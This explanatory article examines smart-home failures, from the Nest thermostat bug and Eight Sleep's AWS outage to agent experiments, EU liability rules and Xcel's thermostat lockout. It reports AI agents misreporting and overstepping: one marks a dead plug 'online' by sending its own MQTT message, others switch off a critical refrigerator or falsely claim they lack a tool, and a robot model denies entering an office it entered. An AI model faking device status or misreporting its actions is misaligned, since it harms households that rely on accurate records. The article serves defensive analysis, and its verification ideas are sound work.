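Matt Rogers, Nest's co-founder and head of engineering, blamed the fault on a December update. The bug caused no symptoms for about two weeks, so anyone who checked the heating the morning after the update would have found nothing wrong. Then thermostats began to go offline. Nest notified customers that updated thermostats might stop responding or charge their batteries so poorly that they shut down.

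Reports disagree about which update was responsible. The Register's *Nest thermostat owners out in the cold after software update cockup* names version 5.1.3 and says Nest released it in December, but Google's release notes date that version to 17 November 2015. The December release was version 5.1.5, which went to European thermostats and a limited number in the US and Canada before reaching all the others in January. Nest blamed "version 5.1.3 or later" in a notice quoted in *Smart home glitch leaves people cold and confused*, so both versions could have had the bug. Updates could also take weeks to reach every thermostat, so some homes may have received the November version in December. Residents would have struggled to link a cold house to a particular update.

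Someone had to be in the house to repair the thermostat because customers could not fix the fault through the app, according to Engadget's *Software bug forced Nest thermostats offline*. Nest published nine steps, including taking the thermostat off the wall, charging it from a USB cable for 15 minutes, putting it back, pressing a series of buttons and charging it again for at least an hour. It offered to send an electrician to customers who couldn't manage this.

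Nest soon said it had fixed the problem for 99.5% of customers. That could be a share of all customers or only of those affected. If it included all customers, it would be weak evidence that the fix worked, because most may never have had the fault. Google's release notes list another update on 21 January for thermostats that responded slowly or not at all.

### Why the baby noticed before any alarm

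The thermostat measured the temperature, switched the heating and reported to the app, so all three stopped when its battery ran out. Nest had added "safety temperature alerts" in June 2015, according to the release notes, but a thermostat without power can't detect or report a cold room. The thermometer in the baby's room still worked, but it couldn't wake anyone.

People who looked for the failure could see it. One travelling customer noticed that the thermostat was offline, guessed that the battery was low and called Nest, which knew about the problem but had no solution. Detecting the fault remotely did not help because nobody was at the house to make the repair. An alarm for an empty house therefore has to reach somebody nearby who has a key.

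### How quickly an empty house gets cold

A simple formula estimates how much time the household has:

T(t) = T_out + (T_0 − T_out)e^(−t/τ)

T(t) is the indoor temperature t hours after the heating stops, T_0 is the indoor temperature when it stops, and T_out is the outdoor temperature. The time constant τ describes how well the house holds its heat. After τ hours, the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures has shrunk to about 37% of its original size.

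Suppose the house starts at 20 °C, it is −10 °C outside, and τ is 40 hours, an illustrative value. An alarm set to 16 °C goes off when the difference between indoors and outdoors has fallen from 30 degrees to 26, which takes 40 × ln(30/26), or about 5.7 hours. The house reaches 5 °C after 40 × ln(30/15), or about 27.7 hours, which is 22 hours after the alarm. Water freezes at 0 °C, but pipes in outer walls and lofts can be several degrees colder than the rooms, so 5 °C is a sensible limit.

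The time available depends strongly on the house and the weather:

| Situation | Alarm goes off | House reaches 5 °C | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 5.7 hours | 27.7 hours | 22.0 hours |
| House that loses heat twice as fast (τ = 20 hours) | 2.9 hours | 13.9 hours | 11.0 hours |
| Milder weather (0 °C outside) | 8.9 hours | 55.5 hours | 46.5 hours |
| Holiday setting of 12 °C, with the alarm at 10 °C | 3.8 hours | 15.3 hours | 11.5 hours |

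An agent that lowers the heating to 12 °C for a holiday saves energy but nearly halves the time before the pipes are at risk if the heating fails. The household should consider this when setting the lowest temperature the agent may choose. It should also allow a wide margin, because the formula treats the whole house as one temperature and ignores sunshine and wind.

The 16 °C alarm would have been too late for Bilton's family, because the baby's room was still at about 18 °C when the baby cried. An alarm at 19 °C would go off after about 1.4 hours in the example house, but it would also go off whenever somebody aired the bedroom. A household could limit the higher threshold to nighttime, when the windows are closed.

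### Five ways to detect the failure

The simplest method is for the thermostat to send a short "alive" message every few minutes, and for another machine to raise an alarm when the messages stop. Nest's thermostats normally communicated with its servers, so the company could have alerted the owner of any thermostat that stopped sending messages. A router restart also interrupts the messages, so the alarm should wait before going off. The example house cools by only about 0.7 °C during an hour's wait. But the messages show only that the thermostat can send them. If the boiler has lost pressure, they will continue while the house gets cold.

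A watchdog inside the thermostat could restart a frozen program, which might have revived some of the unresponsive devices, but it could not have recharged an empty battery. A watchdog with its own power supply could switch control to a backup thermostat. Bilton mentions a San Francisco resident, Kent Goldman, who bought a mechanical thermostat for about $25 to replace his Nest after waiting on hold with the company for more than an hour. A heating engineer can often wire a mechanical thermostat in beside a smart one and set it to start the boiler when the temperature falls to 10 °C, without any software or timer.

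A separate temperature sensor can detect a cold house from almost any cause, including a dead thermostat, a broken boiler or an open window, but only after the house has cooled. It needs its own battery and, ideally, its own connection, because a failed router would otherwise stop alerts from both the thermostat and the sensor.

Comparing the command with its physical effect is faster. If the setpoint is 20 °C but the room has cooled by more than a degree in two hours, the heating is probably not working, whatever the hub has recorded. Without heating, the example house would cool by about 1.5 °C in that time. This check also needs the separate sensor, because the hub's last reading from a dead thermostat might still be 21 °C.

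The last method is to write rules about states that must never occur, such as "the thermostat is unavailable while it is freezing outside". These rules have to treat a missing reading as a violation. Otherwise, an old reading of 21 °C would go on satisfying a rule against cold rooms all night.

Applied to the Nest fault in the example house, the five methods would have worked as follows:

| Method | Result | Delay after the thermostat died | What it can miss |
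|---|---|---|---|
| "Alive" signal | Alarm about a silent thermostat | About 1 hour | A boiler that does not start |
| Backup thermostat at 10 °C | House stays at about 10 °C | Heating restarts after 16.2 hours | Boiler faults; nobody learns of the failure |
| Separate sensor with alarm at 16 °C | Alarm about a cold house | 5.7 hours | A cold spot far from the sensor |
| Command compared with effect | Alarm about heating that has no effect | About 2 hours | Faults on days when no heating is needed |
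| Rule against a missing thermostat in frost | Alarm about a dangerous state | As soon as the hub marks it unavailable | Dangers for which nobody wrote a rule |

A separate sensor and an alarm for missing signals would protect most homes at low cost.

### Comparing reports with physical effects

*Physical Event Verification in Smart Homes* (Birnbach, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) describes Peeves, a system designed to automatically compare what a device reports with what happens in the room. Peeves learns the physical traces of each event. A closing door, for example, shakes an accelerometer and changes the air pressure. When a device reports an event, Peeves checks whether the other sensors recorded the expected traces.

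The researchers tested Peeves for two weeks in an office used by four people, with 48 sensors and 22 types of event. For 15 types, it detected at least 99.9% of false reports without rejecting any real event. It detected 98.93% of false reports that the radiator had turned on, but only 7.65% of false reports that it had turned off. A radiator stays warm long after its valve closes, so turning it off has little immediate effect for sensors to detect. The test data contained only about 20 real events of each kind, but the difference is too large to be explained by the small sample.

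Real faults also occurred in the office. A window shade acknowledged commands but didn't move, and a blocked pin made a smart radiator valve heat constantly without detecting a fault. Birnbach and colleagues note that such mismatches are especially common when a smart controller is added to an ordinary device. Most smart thermostats are controllers of this kind, added to a boiler from another manufacturer.

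Peeves could not have caught the Nest fault, because it starts a check only when a device reports something, and a dead thermostat reports nothing. *Haunted house*, a follow-up by the Oxford group, also looks for real events that no device reported. That is closer to the Nest case, but the evidence of a dead thermostat is a slow fall in temperature over several hours, not a sudden event.

*HAWatcher* (Fu, Zeng and Du, 2021) instead works out what should happen in a home and raises an alarm when something else happens. It gets some expectations from the home's automations, such as "when there is motion in the hall, the light comes on". It proposes others from the types and locations of the devices, then tests them against three weeks of records. In the main test home, it began with more than 2,000 possible relationships and kept 130.

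In one example from the HAWatcher paper, an electric heater is plugged into a smart plug with a broken switch. The hub records the plug as off, but the plug's power meter shows that the heater is still running. HAWatcher would detect the contradiction.

Fu and colleagues created 62 kinds of fault and attack across four homes. In the main home, their system found 94.12% of the faults, and an average of 97.83% of its alarms were correct. A standard method that learned only from event records found 45.19%, and 17.15% of its alarms were correct. For safety, the researchers did not create faults in heaters, so the results don't show how well the system detects the failures that matter most in winter.

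During the test week, HAWatcher also raised 13 alarms unrelated to the created faults. Nine were about sensor messages that arrived late. Fu and colleagues counted only the other four as false alarms, which occurred because residents had stood outside before opening the front door or left it open. A resident would still receive almost two alarms a day about minor matters, and might mute them before a real emergency. The system should log late messages and wake people only for dangerous faults.

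With a separate temperature sensor, HAWatcher's method could probably have caught the Nest fault by detecting that the heating failed to start after the room fell below the setpoint.

Software can also reduce the number of contradictions. *Transactuations* (Sengupta, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues, 2019) adapts the database transaction, which either completes fully or has no effect. If a bank transfer fails halfway, the database restores both accounts. A home can't always undo a physical action, but an app can wait to record success until the device has responded. Slides by Sengupta and colleagues quote a customer whose house was robbed during a holiday. The alarm never sounded, although the system recorded the burglars' movements.

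Transactuations would help in cases where an app recorded "heating on" even though its command to the thermostat had failed. But they would not have kept the Nest's battery charged or alerted anyone that it was empty.

### Rules with a gap for empty houses

A list of forbidden states is only useful if it includes the right ones. Li, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *From Ideal to Real*, tested ten rules in a simulated one-room home. One rule forbids running the heater and the air conditioner together. Another keeps the temperature between 16 and 32 °C while people are at home or asleep. The simulation used weather recorded in Massachusetts between 2018 and 2023, and a program checked the rules every minute.

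Without simulated residents, the home broke only four of the ten rules, and more often in cold weather. Li and colleagues then had small language models play a resident who changed the devices every half hour. The home broke all the rules more often, with one peak in January and others in hot weather. Rules that work in a test in May may therefore fail in winter or when residents start changing the devices.

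The size of the increase is weak evidence about real people. The models (two versions of Vicuna and one of Llama 2) date from 2023, and their instructions were confusing. For most devices, 1 meant on and 0 meant off, but for the window, 0 meant open. The rule about closing the window when everyone is out was among those the models broke most often, perhaps partly because of this coding.

A more important problem is in the rules themselves, which require warmth only while somebody is at home or asleep. Another rule's formula requires the heater to be off whenever nobody is home. An empty house could cool to −5 °C and burst its pipes without breaking any of the ten rules. A household that copies such a list should add a minimum temperature that applies at all times.

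### Can a language model spot the fault?

An agent could also check the home's data for faults itself. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on this task with 4,400 examples, half normal and half faulty. Some examples showed the state of 62 devices at one moment, while others showed a history of changes, such as a humidifier that kept running while the air became drier. The researchers created the faults by editing normal data.

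The table shows two of the stronger models. The last column gives the calculated number of false alarms a household would get if the model checked the home every hour and nothing was wrong.

| Model and data | Faults found | Normal examples flagged as faulty | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, snapshot | 68.9% | 5.5% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5, history | 48.8% | 22.2% | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, snapshot | 85.6% | 47.2% | 11.3 |
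| Gemini 2.5 Pro, history | 91.0% | 78.2% | 18.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro found almost all the faults in the histories because it flagged almost everything. These models date from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better. But a home runs normally for nearly all of the 8,760 hours in a year, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

The models also had trouble identifying the faulty devices. Zou and colleagues scored the overlap between the devices a model named and the devices at fault, with 1 as a perfect match. The best scores were 0.49 for snapshots and 0.37 for histories. This matters if an agent then tries to make a repair, as in the Oregon State experiment in the next section.

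A timer is cheaper and more reliable than any of these models at detecting that a thermostat has stopped reporting. An agent would be more useful after the alarm, when it could check the weather forecast, estimate how soon the pipes might freeze and message a neighbour.

### When the cloud fails: heated beds in October 2025

The Nest fault was inside the thermostat. On 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, disabled devices that had no faults of their own. They included Eight Sleep beds, which cost $2,600 or more, use water to heat and cool the sleeper, and can reach 110 °F (43 °C).

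The beds depended on Eight Sleep's cloud service for control. When the cloud service went down, people could not use the app, and many beds kept their last setting, according to the AI Incident Database. As with the Nest, people noticed the failure because they could feel it. PCWorld's *These smart beds began roasting their owners during AWS outage* (2025) quotes a customer who woke up sweating at 3 a.m. and found that the bed's side buttons did not work either. Another customer's bed was stuck at an incline.

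Eight Sleep's chief executive, Matteo Franceschetti, apologised and promised to make the beds "outage-proof". The company began releasing a new mode the next day, as BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025) reports. The mode lets the app communicate directly with the bed when the cloud is unavailable, so the user can change the temperature, flatten the base or turn the bed off.

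This is a form of local fallback, meaning that a device stays usable or keeps running safely without its cloud service. Eight Sleep's version depends on the sleeper waking up and opening the app, so it would not help a small child or a person who can't use a phone. A safer bed would also limit how long it heats without a new command and then return to a neutral temperature.

The same rule would be dangerous for central heating, which needs a fail-safe that keeps it running, such as a schedule stored on the thermostat. If an agent turns the heating down to 14 °C for two hours to avoid high prices, the end time should be stored on the thermostat or the hub. Otherwise, an outage could stop the agent from turning it back up.

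An outage can also disable the alarm if the agent, the thermostat's app and the alert service all run on the same company's cloud. At least one alarm should sound inside the house or use a mobile connection that doesn't depend on that cloud. Local fallback would not have helped the Nest customers, however, because their thermostats had no power.

### Who pays for a burst pipe

In 2016, Nest's 8,000-word service agreement barred customers from suing the company or joining a class action, according to Bilton's column. They had to use arbitration, a private procedure outside the courts. Sonia Gill, a lawyer at the consumer group Public Citizen, told Bilton that the terms also limited damages and required customers to travel to San Francisco. Customers also had to keep the proceedings confidential, so they could not warn others about a fault they discovered.

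European rules on liability for defective products are about to become much more favourable to households. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left a gap for products first sold that day, and a correction in May 2026 changed it to "after 8 December". EU countries must write the directive into national law.

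The directive treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If a fault like Nest's burst a pipe in a home covered by the new rules, several provisions would help the household:

- A manufacturer can normally avoid liability if the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. This defence does not apply when the defect comes from a software update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.
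- A court presumes that a product is defective if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. The manufacturer can try to disprove this.
- A contract cannot limit or exclude the manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

Compensation covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, and the financial losses that result. It would cover a ruined floor but not the thermostat itself. It would not cover a high electricity bill on its own, so a household whose agent charged the car at the most expensive hour would have to rely on other laws or its contract. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, for example by ignoring repeated warnings about a cold house.

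Thermostats already on the market stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). A routine bug fix would probably not be enough, because the directive generally requires a change that the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment and that creates or increases a danger. Free open-source software developed outside a business is exempt, which could matter to a household that connects a volunteer's add-on to its heating.

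Proving which product failed may be the hardest part. *Nest, the Poster Child for the Smart Home, Is Having Relationship Issues* (Higginbotham, 2016) describes a different fault, from December 2015. Higginbotham's Nest thermostat was set to 68 °F (20 °C) but kept raising the temperature to 76 °F (24 °C) at night. Nest blamed a connected garage door opener, which could not change the temperature. It then blamed a fitness tracker, and the problem stopped after Higginbotham disconnected it. Nest told another customer that the app Numerous was responsible, but the app had permission only to read the temperature. Nest later admitted that a server problem made it hard to trace faults involving other companies' products.

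An agent adds another company that may be at fault. If an agent sets a thermostat to 5 °C in January and the pipes freeze, the thermostat's maker could argue that its product followed a valid command, while the agent's developer could blame the thermostat for accepting it. Under the directive, a court has to consider how a product can be expected to work with other connected products. If both products are defective, the household can seek full compensation from either company. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the household has made a plausible case. The household should still keep its own record of commands and room temperatures where the agent can't change it, because a company's records may show only that the command succeeded.

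## Agents managing a power cut: the Oregon State experiment

A power cut can disable the thermostat, the router and most alarms at once. In November 2026, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested whether agents could manage a home through a power cut, from the first warning until repairs were finished. They modelled the agents' job on that of a grid operator, who prepares for a storm, rations the remaining supply and restores service in order of priority.

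The researchers connected nine models, each running in a ReAct loop, to a live Home Assistant system with simulated devices and gave them the broad access described earlier. To start an outage, they marked every device offline through MQTT, a messaging system that many home devices use to report their state. After a delay, some devices resumed normally, while others came back switched off, came back with the wrong setpoint or stayed unavailable. These outcomes were random, but every run contained at least one fault.

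The agents got four hours' warning of the power cut, one hour's warning or none. The researchers prepared 15 sets of starting conditions, which fixed the car's charge, the faults and the delays. Testing each set with all three warning options, nine models and two versions of the instructions made 810 runs. The researchers set limits of 30 steps and ten minutes to stop agents that got stuck.

### Before, during and after the outage

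The house used an electric car as its backup battery, so the main task before the outage was to charge the car. The preparation score is

Prep = ΔSoC_agent / ΔSoC_max

SoC is the battery's state of charge. The numerator is the charge the agent added, and the denominator is the charge it could have added at the maximum rate. In one run, gpt-oss-20b left the charger at its default rate, and the car charged from 28% to 49%. At the maximum rate it could have reached 69%, so the score would be 21/41, or 51%.

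During the outage, the agent had to find out which devices were offline and decide which ones to power. It also had to save at least 30% of the car's battery in case the family needed to evacuate. The formula for critical demand met is

Q_d(t) = P_crit,served(t) / P_crit,demand(t)

The score is the power that critical devices receive at time t, divided by the power they need. It falls if the agent switches off a critical device or lets the battery run out.

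The formula weights each device by its wattage, not by how dangerous it would be to switch off. If the heating needs 1,850 W, the refrigerator 100 W and a CPAP machine 50 W, an agent that switches off only the CPAP machine still scores 97.5%. The researchers also classed water heaters as critical, although switching one off for a few hours is often sensible in an outage.

After the power returned, the agent had to put every device back to its earlier state, critical devices first. The recovery formula is

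Q(t) = Σ w_i ok_i(t) / Σ w_i

Here ok_i is 1 if device i is back in its earlier state and 0 otherwise, and w_i is its weight, which is higher for critical devices. With illustrative weights of 3 each for the heating and the refrigerator and 1 each for a television and a lamp, an agent scores 7/8 (88%) if it restores everything except the lamp and 5/8 (63%) if it restores everything except the refrigerator.

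### Results by model

The table gives average results with the original instructions. Apart from the first column of figures, they cover all three warning periods.

| Model | Battery added with 4 hours' warning (percentage points) | Critical demand met | Battery left when power returned | Device status reported correctly | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34 | 93% | 15% | 97% | 96% |
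| Qwen3.8-27B | 40 | 84% | 20% | 99% | 94% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 20 | 96% | 8% | 84% | 82% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38 | 96% | 16% | 99% | 81% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 20 | 93% | 9% | 70% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 95% | 7% | 86% | 56% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 | 92% | 7% | 75% | 37% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 20 | 93% | 7% | 67% | 30% |
| GPT-5-nano | 20 | 93% | 6% | 39% | 20% |

The models differed most in how many faults they fixed. They differed little in the share of critical demand they met, probably because an agent that does nothing leaves every device running until the battery is empty. GPT-5-nano met 93% of critical demand but fixed only a fifth of the faults.

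Six of the nine models added exactly 20 points of charge on average, about what the default charging rate provides in four hours. The other three usually raised the rate. Raising the rate doesn't require an agent, since a fixed automation could set the charger to its maximum whenever an outage warning arrives.

With four hours' warning, only the same three models' cars had more than 30% left on average when the power returned. With an hour's warning or none, no model's average reached the reserve.

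Most of these models are small or cheap, and today's leading models would probably do better. But a cloud agent is useless if the outage cuts off the broadband, so the relevant models are small ones that can run at home. Qwen3.8-27B needs about 14 GB of memory and can run on a home computer, but the computer also needs backup power. If it drew 300 W continuously, it would use more electricity than the refrigerator.

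All 810 runs took place in one test home, which the researchers built by hand. The 15 sets of conditions show how results vary with the faults, but not how they would vary with different equipment. Simulated devices also can't show what happens physically when the power returns, such as whether the main fuse blows if the heat pump, water heater and charger all start together.

### A better prompt that cut power to critical devices

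The researchers then used an automatic method called GEPA to improve the agents' instructions. GEPA uses a language model to analyse earlier attempts and rewrite the prompt, and it keeps the versions that score well. They ran it on 30 other simulated homes, with eight more for checking. The resulting instructions were longer and more detailed.

Some of the improvement was real. With four hours' warning, Gemma-4-31B now added 41 points of charge instead of 20. But six of the nine models saved more battery while supplying less of the critical demand, and the change was statistically clear for all six. Qwen3.8-27B changed the most:

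| Warning | Critical demand met, original prompt | Critical demand met, optimised prompt | Battery left, original prompt | Battery left, optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 100% | 84% | 38% | 42% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 55% | 16% | 24% |
| None | 75% | 47% | 7% | 16% |
| Average | 84% | 62% | 20% | 28% |

For evacuation, this looks like a poor trade-off. With four hours' warning, the average car already had enough charge to leave, and the optimised agent cut power to critical devices to save a little more. In the other two cases it cut even more of their power, and the average car still fell short of the 30% reserve. Some individual runs may have reached 30%, and any extra charge would also help in a longer outage.

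A single overall score would not show the change. For the outage itself, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez plot the average of three figures: critical demand met, battery left as a share of the reserve, and statuses reported correctly. Qwen3.8-27B's average results give a score of 83% with both prompts: (84 + 67 + 99)/3 with the original and (62 + 93 + 95)/3 with the optimised one. A household that compared only these scores would see no difference, even though critical devices received over a quarter less power with the optimised prompt.

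The results don't show which devices lost power. The optimised prompt may have been an improvement if the agent mostly switched off water heaters, but it was dangerous if the agent switched off heating in winter or a CPAP machine. The right balance also depends on the household. A family in the path of a wildfire needs the car more than hot water, while someone who depends on medical equipment may need power at home most. It is safer to decide first which devices must stay on, and let the agent switch off only the others to save battery.

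### Six kinds of failure

The researchers read the records of the agents' reasoning and actions and sorted the failures into six types.

**Inaction** means an agent understood the problem but did nothing about it. With four hours' warning, gpt-oss-120b wrote that the car needed charging, then wrongly claimed that it had no tool for changing the charger's settings. In another run, gpt-oss-20b ignored the warning and reported, "Nothing was wrong. No fixes were needed." A household could catch this with a simple program that checks whether the car is charging at the maximum rate ten minutes after a warning.

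**Assumptions** were cases where an agent relied on its own earlier notes instead of looking up a device's history. After one outage, gpt-oss-120b left the car charger off because its notes listed "off" as the charger's normal state.

**Incorrect context** means applying a rule at the wrong stage. The optimised prompt told agents not to charge the car while it was powering the house. This is correct during an outage, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept following the rule after the power returned and did not resume charging, so the resident might not discover the mistake until leaving for work.

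**Tool navigation** covers trouble finding or using the right tool. Gemma-4-26B had to switch several devices back on, but it sent a list to a tool that accepted only one device at a time. It succeeded on the third attempt. Error messages make these failures relatively easy to detect, but each failed attempt takes time.

**Role drift** means an agent started doing a different job. GPT-5-nano received a disaster alert, treated it as a software fault and drafted a bug report for Home Assistant's developers. Other agents wrote automations for the next outage while the current one continued.

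**Safety concerns** include repairing minor devices before critical ones. The two most serious cases also fall under this heading.

### The refrigerator

The agent that switched off a refrigerator despite its "critical" label, mentioned earlier, was trying to save power after a four-hour warning.

Cutting power to the refrigerator would have saved very little energy. A typical refrigerator uses about 1 kWh a day, less than 2% of a 60 kWh car battery, while a 3 kW water heater uses 1 kWh in 20 minutes. A closed refrigerator keeps food safe for only about four hours without power, and some medicines, such as insulin, also need to stay cold.

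The mistake barely affects the published scores. A refrigerator uses so little power that, even with it switched off in one of 15 runs, gpt-oss-20b's average in the four-hour scenarios still rounds to 100% of critical demand met. Anyone choosing a model from the results table would therefore not see the mistake.

In a real house, this failure would be easy to detect because the hub would correctly record the plug as off. A rule on the hub could then raise an alarm, provided the alarm works without broadband. Denying agents permission to control the plug would prevent the failure.

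### A dead plug marked "online"

GPT-5-mini, which falsely set the television plug's status to "online" in the case described earlier, was one of the most accurate models at reporting device status during the outage. Its instructions were to report anything still broken, so it could have listed the plug instead of sending the hub a false message.

MQTT makes this possible. Devices send their messages to a central program called a broker, which passes them on to the hub. Each message belongs to a topic, such as "availability of the television plug", and the broker can keep the latest message on a topic for any program that connects later. By default, neither the broker nor the hub checks that a message about a device came from that device.

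A false message of this kind can last a long time. Restarting the hub would not clear it, because the broker would send the same message again. Brokers can announce that a device is offline when its connection drops, but a dead plug is already disconnected, so it would not trigger that announcement.

The simulation may have made the agent more likely to use this trick. The plug was simulated, and the researchers had created the outage by sending "offline" messages, so the agent could undo the fault by sending a message too. In a real house with MQTT devices, the agent's message would still change the record, but the plug would stay dead.

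To detect the false status, a household needs evidence from a source the agent can't write to. The table compares the options for a dead plug that normally connects by Wi-Fi.

| Evidence | What it would show | Could the agent fake it with MQTT messages? |
|---|---|---|
| The hub's status | "Online" | Yes, as it did here |
| The plug's own power meter | No new readings; the hub may still display an old one | Yes, if the readings also arrive through MQTT |
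| The router's list of connected devices | The plug is missing | No |
| The broker's log, if it records senders | The "online" message came from the hub's connection, not the plug's | No |
| A separate meter at the fuse box | No change when the agent switches the plug on | No, if its readings reach the checking program by another route |

A power reading is therefore good evidence only if it is new and comes from a separate meter. It also works better for devices that draw a lot of power. A television on standby draws around 1 W, too little to detect at the fuse box, but a 1,500 W heater is easy to see. If the house uses 400 W before the command and 1,900 W just afterwards, the heater is almost certainly on. A kettle could cause a similar jump, so the program could switch the heater off and on again to make sure. It should never test medical equipment this way.

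The agent could create the false status because it had permission to send any MQTT message. This looks like operate permission, because hubs use MQTT to command devices, but it also lets an agent rewrite the records that everyone else reads. Home Assistant's REST API has a similar weakness, because one of its commands changes a device's recorded state without contacting the device.

The household can remove this ability and still let the agent control the plug by giving it only Home Assistant's narrow "Device control" tools, which can't send arbitrary messages. If the agent needs wider access for repairs, the broker can restrict who writes to each topic, so that the hub can send commands to the plug but only the plug can report its availability. This restriction has to apply to the hub's own connection, because the agent uses that connection.

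### Can an agent check its own repairs?

An agent that rechecks its own work can catch a device it forgot. Rechecking is much less reliable for confirming that the agent fixed a mistake, because it may repeat the assumption that caused the mistake or, as with the plug, rely on evidence it created.

*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, an earlier study by the same researchers, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, included a more elaborate form of self-checking. Published in October 2026, it compared ReAct with a method called Reflexion, in which another language model checks for signs of confusion or repeated errors after every action. If it finds any, the system writes a revised plan and keeps the last three such plans in memory.

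The researchers tested the methods on the 25 failure scenarios mentioned earlier, which came from a set of 50 that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote and they checked by hand. The set covered ten kinds of problem, including threats to life and software updates that had to be reversed.

They scored the agents' commands with a measure called F1. Suppose the list of correct commands has four entries, and the agent sends five commands, of which three are on the list. Its precision is 3/5, its recall is 3/4, and F1 combines them:

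F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 67%

The results show no sign that self-review makes agents better at handling failures. Averaged over the six models, the scores were 43% for a single attempt, 44% for ReAct and 42% for Reflexion. With the reviewer, gpt-oss-120b rose from 42% to 47% and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 47% to 41%, but both changes are within the margins of error.

F1 is also a poor measure of safety because it penalises an unnecessary lamp command as much as an unnecessary command to switch off the heating. Like HomeBench's scoring, it can mark a successful repair as wrong. The difference in scoring may partly explain why the same models' results differ so much between the two studies. GPT-5-mini scored 45% with ReAct in October but fixed 81% of the faults in November, when the researchers judged the final state of the devices. The November agents also received feedback from a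 live hub and faced only one kind of emergency.

Reflexion would probably not have caught the false "online" status. Its reviewer reads the agent's record of thoughts, actions and results, which would have shown the plug going offline and then coming back. A careful reviewer might detect that the agent had sent the "online" message itself, but would still need outside evidence to determine whether the plug worked.

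An ordinary program could check the repairs more reliably. While the power is on, it would save a record of every device's state where the agent can't change it. After an outage, it would compare the devices with this record and count a repair as complete only when an independent reading matched. The program would also have used the record to correct gpt-oss-120b's mistaken note about the car charger. The agent could still do the work that needs flexibility, such as finding out why a device did not reconnect.

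### Good answers, worse actions

Two recent studies of robots suggest that a household could be misled if it judges an agent in advance by asking what the agent would do in a power cut.

In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios as part of an Anthropic research programme. The models almost always responded safely and honestly when the researchers described the situations in text, but they often failed to understand their surroundings and did much worse when they controlled a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations.

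Claude Fable 5.1 also misreported its own actions. In 62 of 100 simulations, it denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. This differs from the television plug case, where the agent changed the evidence. A record of the robot's movements would expose the denial, just as a hub's own command log would expose an agent that denied switching off the heating.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to expose failures, so these figures don't estimate how often such failures would happen in real homes. The figures do show that a model's safe answers in text are weak evidence that it will act safely.

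*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models for this problem, using eleven tasks in which a request that sounds harmless would cause harm because of something in the scene. In one, somebody asks the robot to move a knife, and the only free space is a child's toy box. Versions of each task ranged from a question in a chat to full control of a simulated robot arm, and the model always received the information that revealed the danger.

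Overall, the models took the unsafe action in 14% of the chat runs and 47% of the runs with the simulated arm. Based on the published counts, the rate was about 38% in a stage where the model received text reports and issued commands one at a time. That stage is the closest to how a home agent operates, since it usually works from a hub's records without seeing the room.

The increase in unsafe actions came entirely from the three open-weight models. Two of them also took part in the Oregon State experiment, where they fixed the most faults. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's share of unsafe actions rose from 2% in chat to 80% with the simulated arm, and Qwen3.8-27B's rose from 42% to 90%. A model that is good at repairs may therefore still fail to notice a hazard and stop. A household might run models like these at home to keep an agent working without broadband.

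The three closed models, including Claude Fable 5.2, showed no measurable increase. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's results, but the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, and Anthropic's researchers were looking for situations where Claude would fail.

In Alt's tests, the models had identified the hazard before going ahead in 55% of the unsafe runs in which they acted step by step. They also gave way to an insistent user about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat. An agent's written warning therefore doesn't mean it will stop, and in a home the warning would help only if somebody read it in time.

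A household would learn more by rehearsing a power cut with the agent than by asking it what it would do. The household could connect the agent to a copy of its hub with simulated devices, using the same tools and permissions, and then send an outage warning. It should check the commands the agent sends and the final state of each device before reading the agent's own report.

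## A utility that overrode thermostats: Colorado, August 2022

When electricity runs short, a utility can sometimes avoid a power cut by reducing demand in many homes at once. On 30 August 2022, Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest utility, did this through smart thermostats and, for the first time, stopped customers from changing the temperature back. No AI agent was involved, but the case shows how a household can give up the ability to override its thermostat for a small payment without realising it.

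### What happened on 30 August

Xcel's AC Rewards programme paid Colorado customers $100 for joining and $25 a year in return for letting the company adjust their thermostats in summer. The programme had 22,190 participants in the state, according to 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time*. The press reported that Xcel locked out about 22,000 customers, but that figure matches the programme's enrolment, so fewer customers probably tried to change the temperature and failed.

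The temperature outside was above 90 °F (32 °C). Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home. The thermostat displayed a message about an "energy emergency", and the setting stayed at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C). The lockout lasted for hours. Some customers reported on social media that it was 88 °F (31 °C) inside their homes. A thermostat locked at 79 °F would still turn on the air conditioning at 88 °F, so those homes may have had a higher setpoint or an air conditioner that couldn't keep up.

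Xcel locked customers out of their thermostats partly because of hot weather and partly because Comanche 3, a 750-megawatt coal unit, had broken down. An Xcel vice president said the breakdown happened too quickly to give customers notice (CPR News, *A heat wave wasn't the only reason Xcel Energy locked customers out*, 2022). Xcel had adjusted thermostats 35 times before, and customers could override the change each time.

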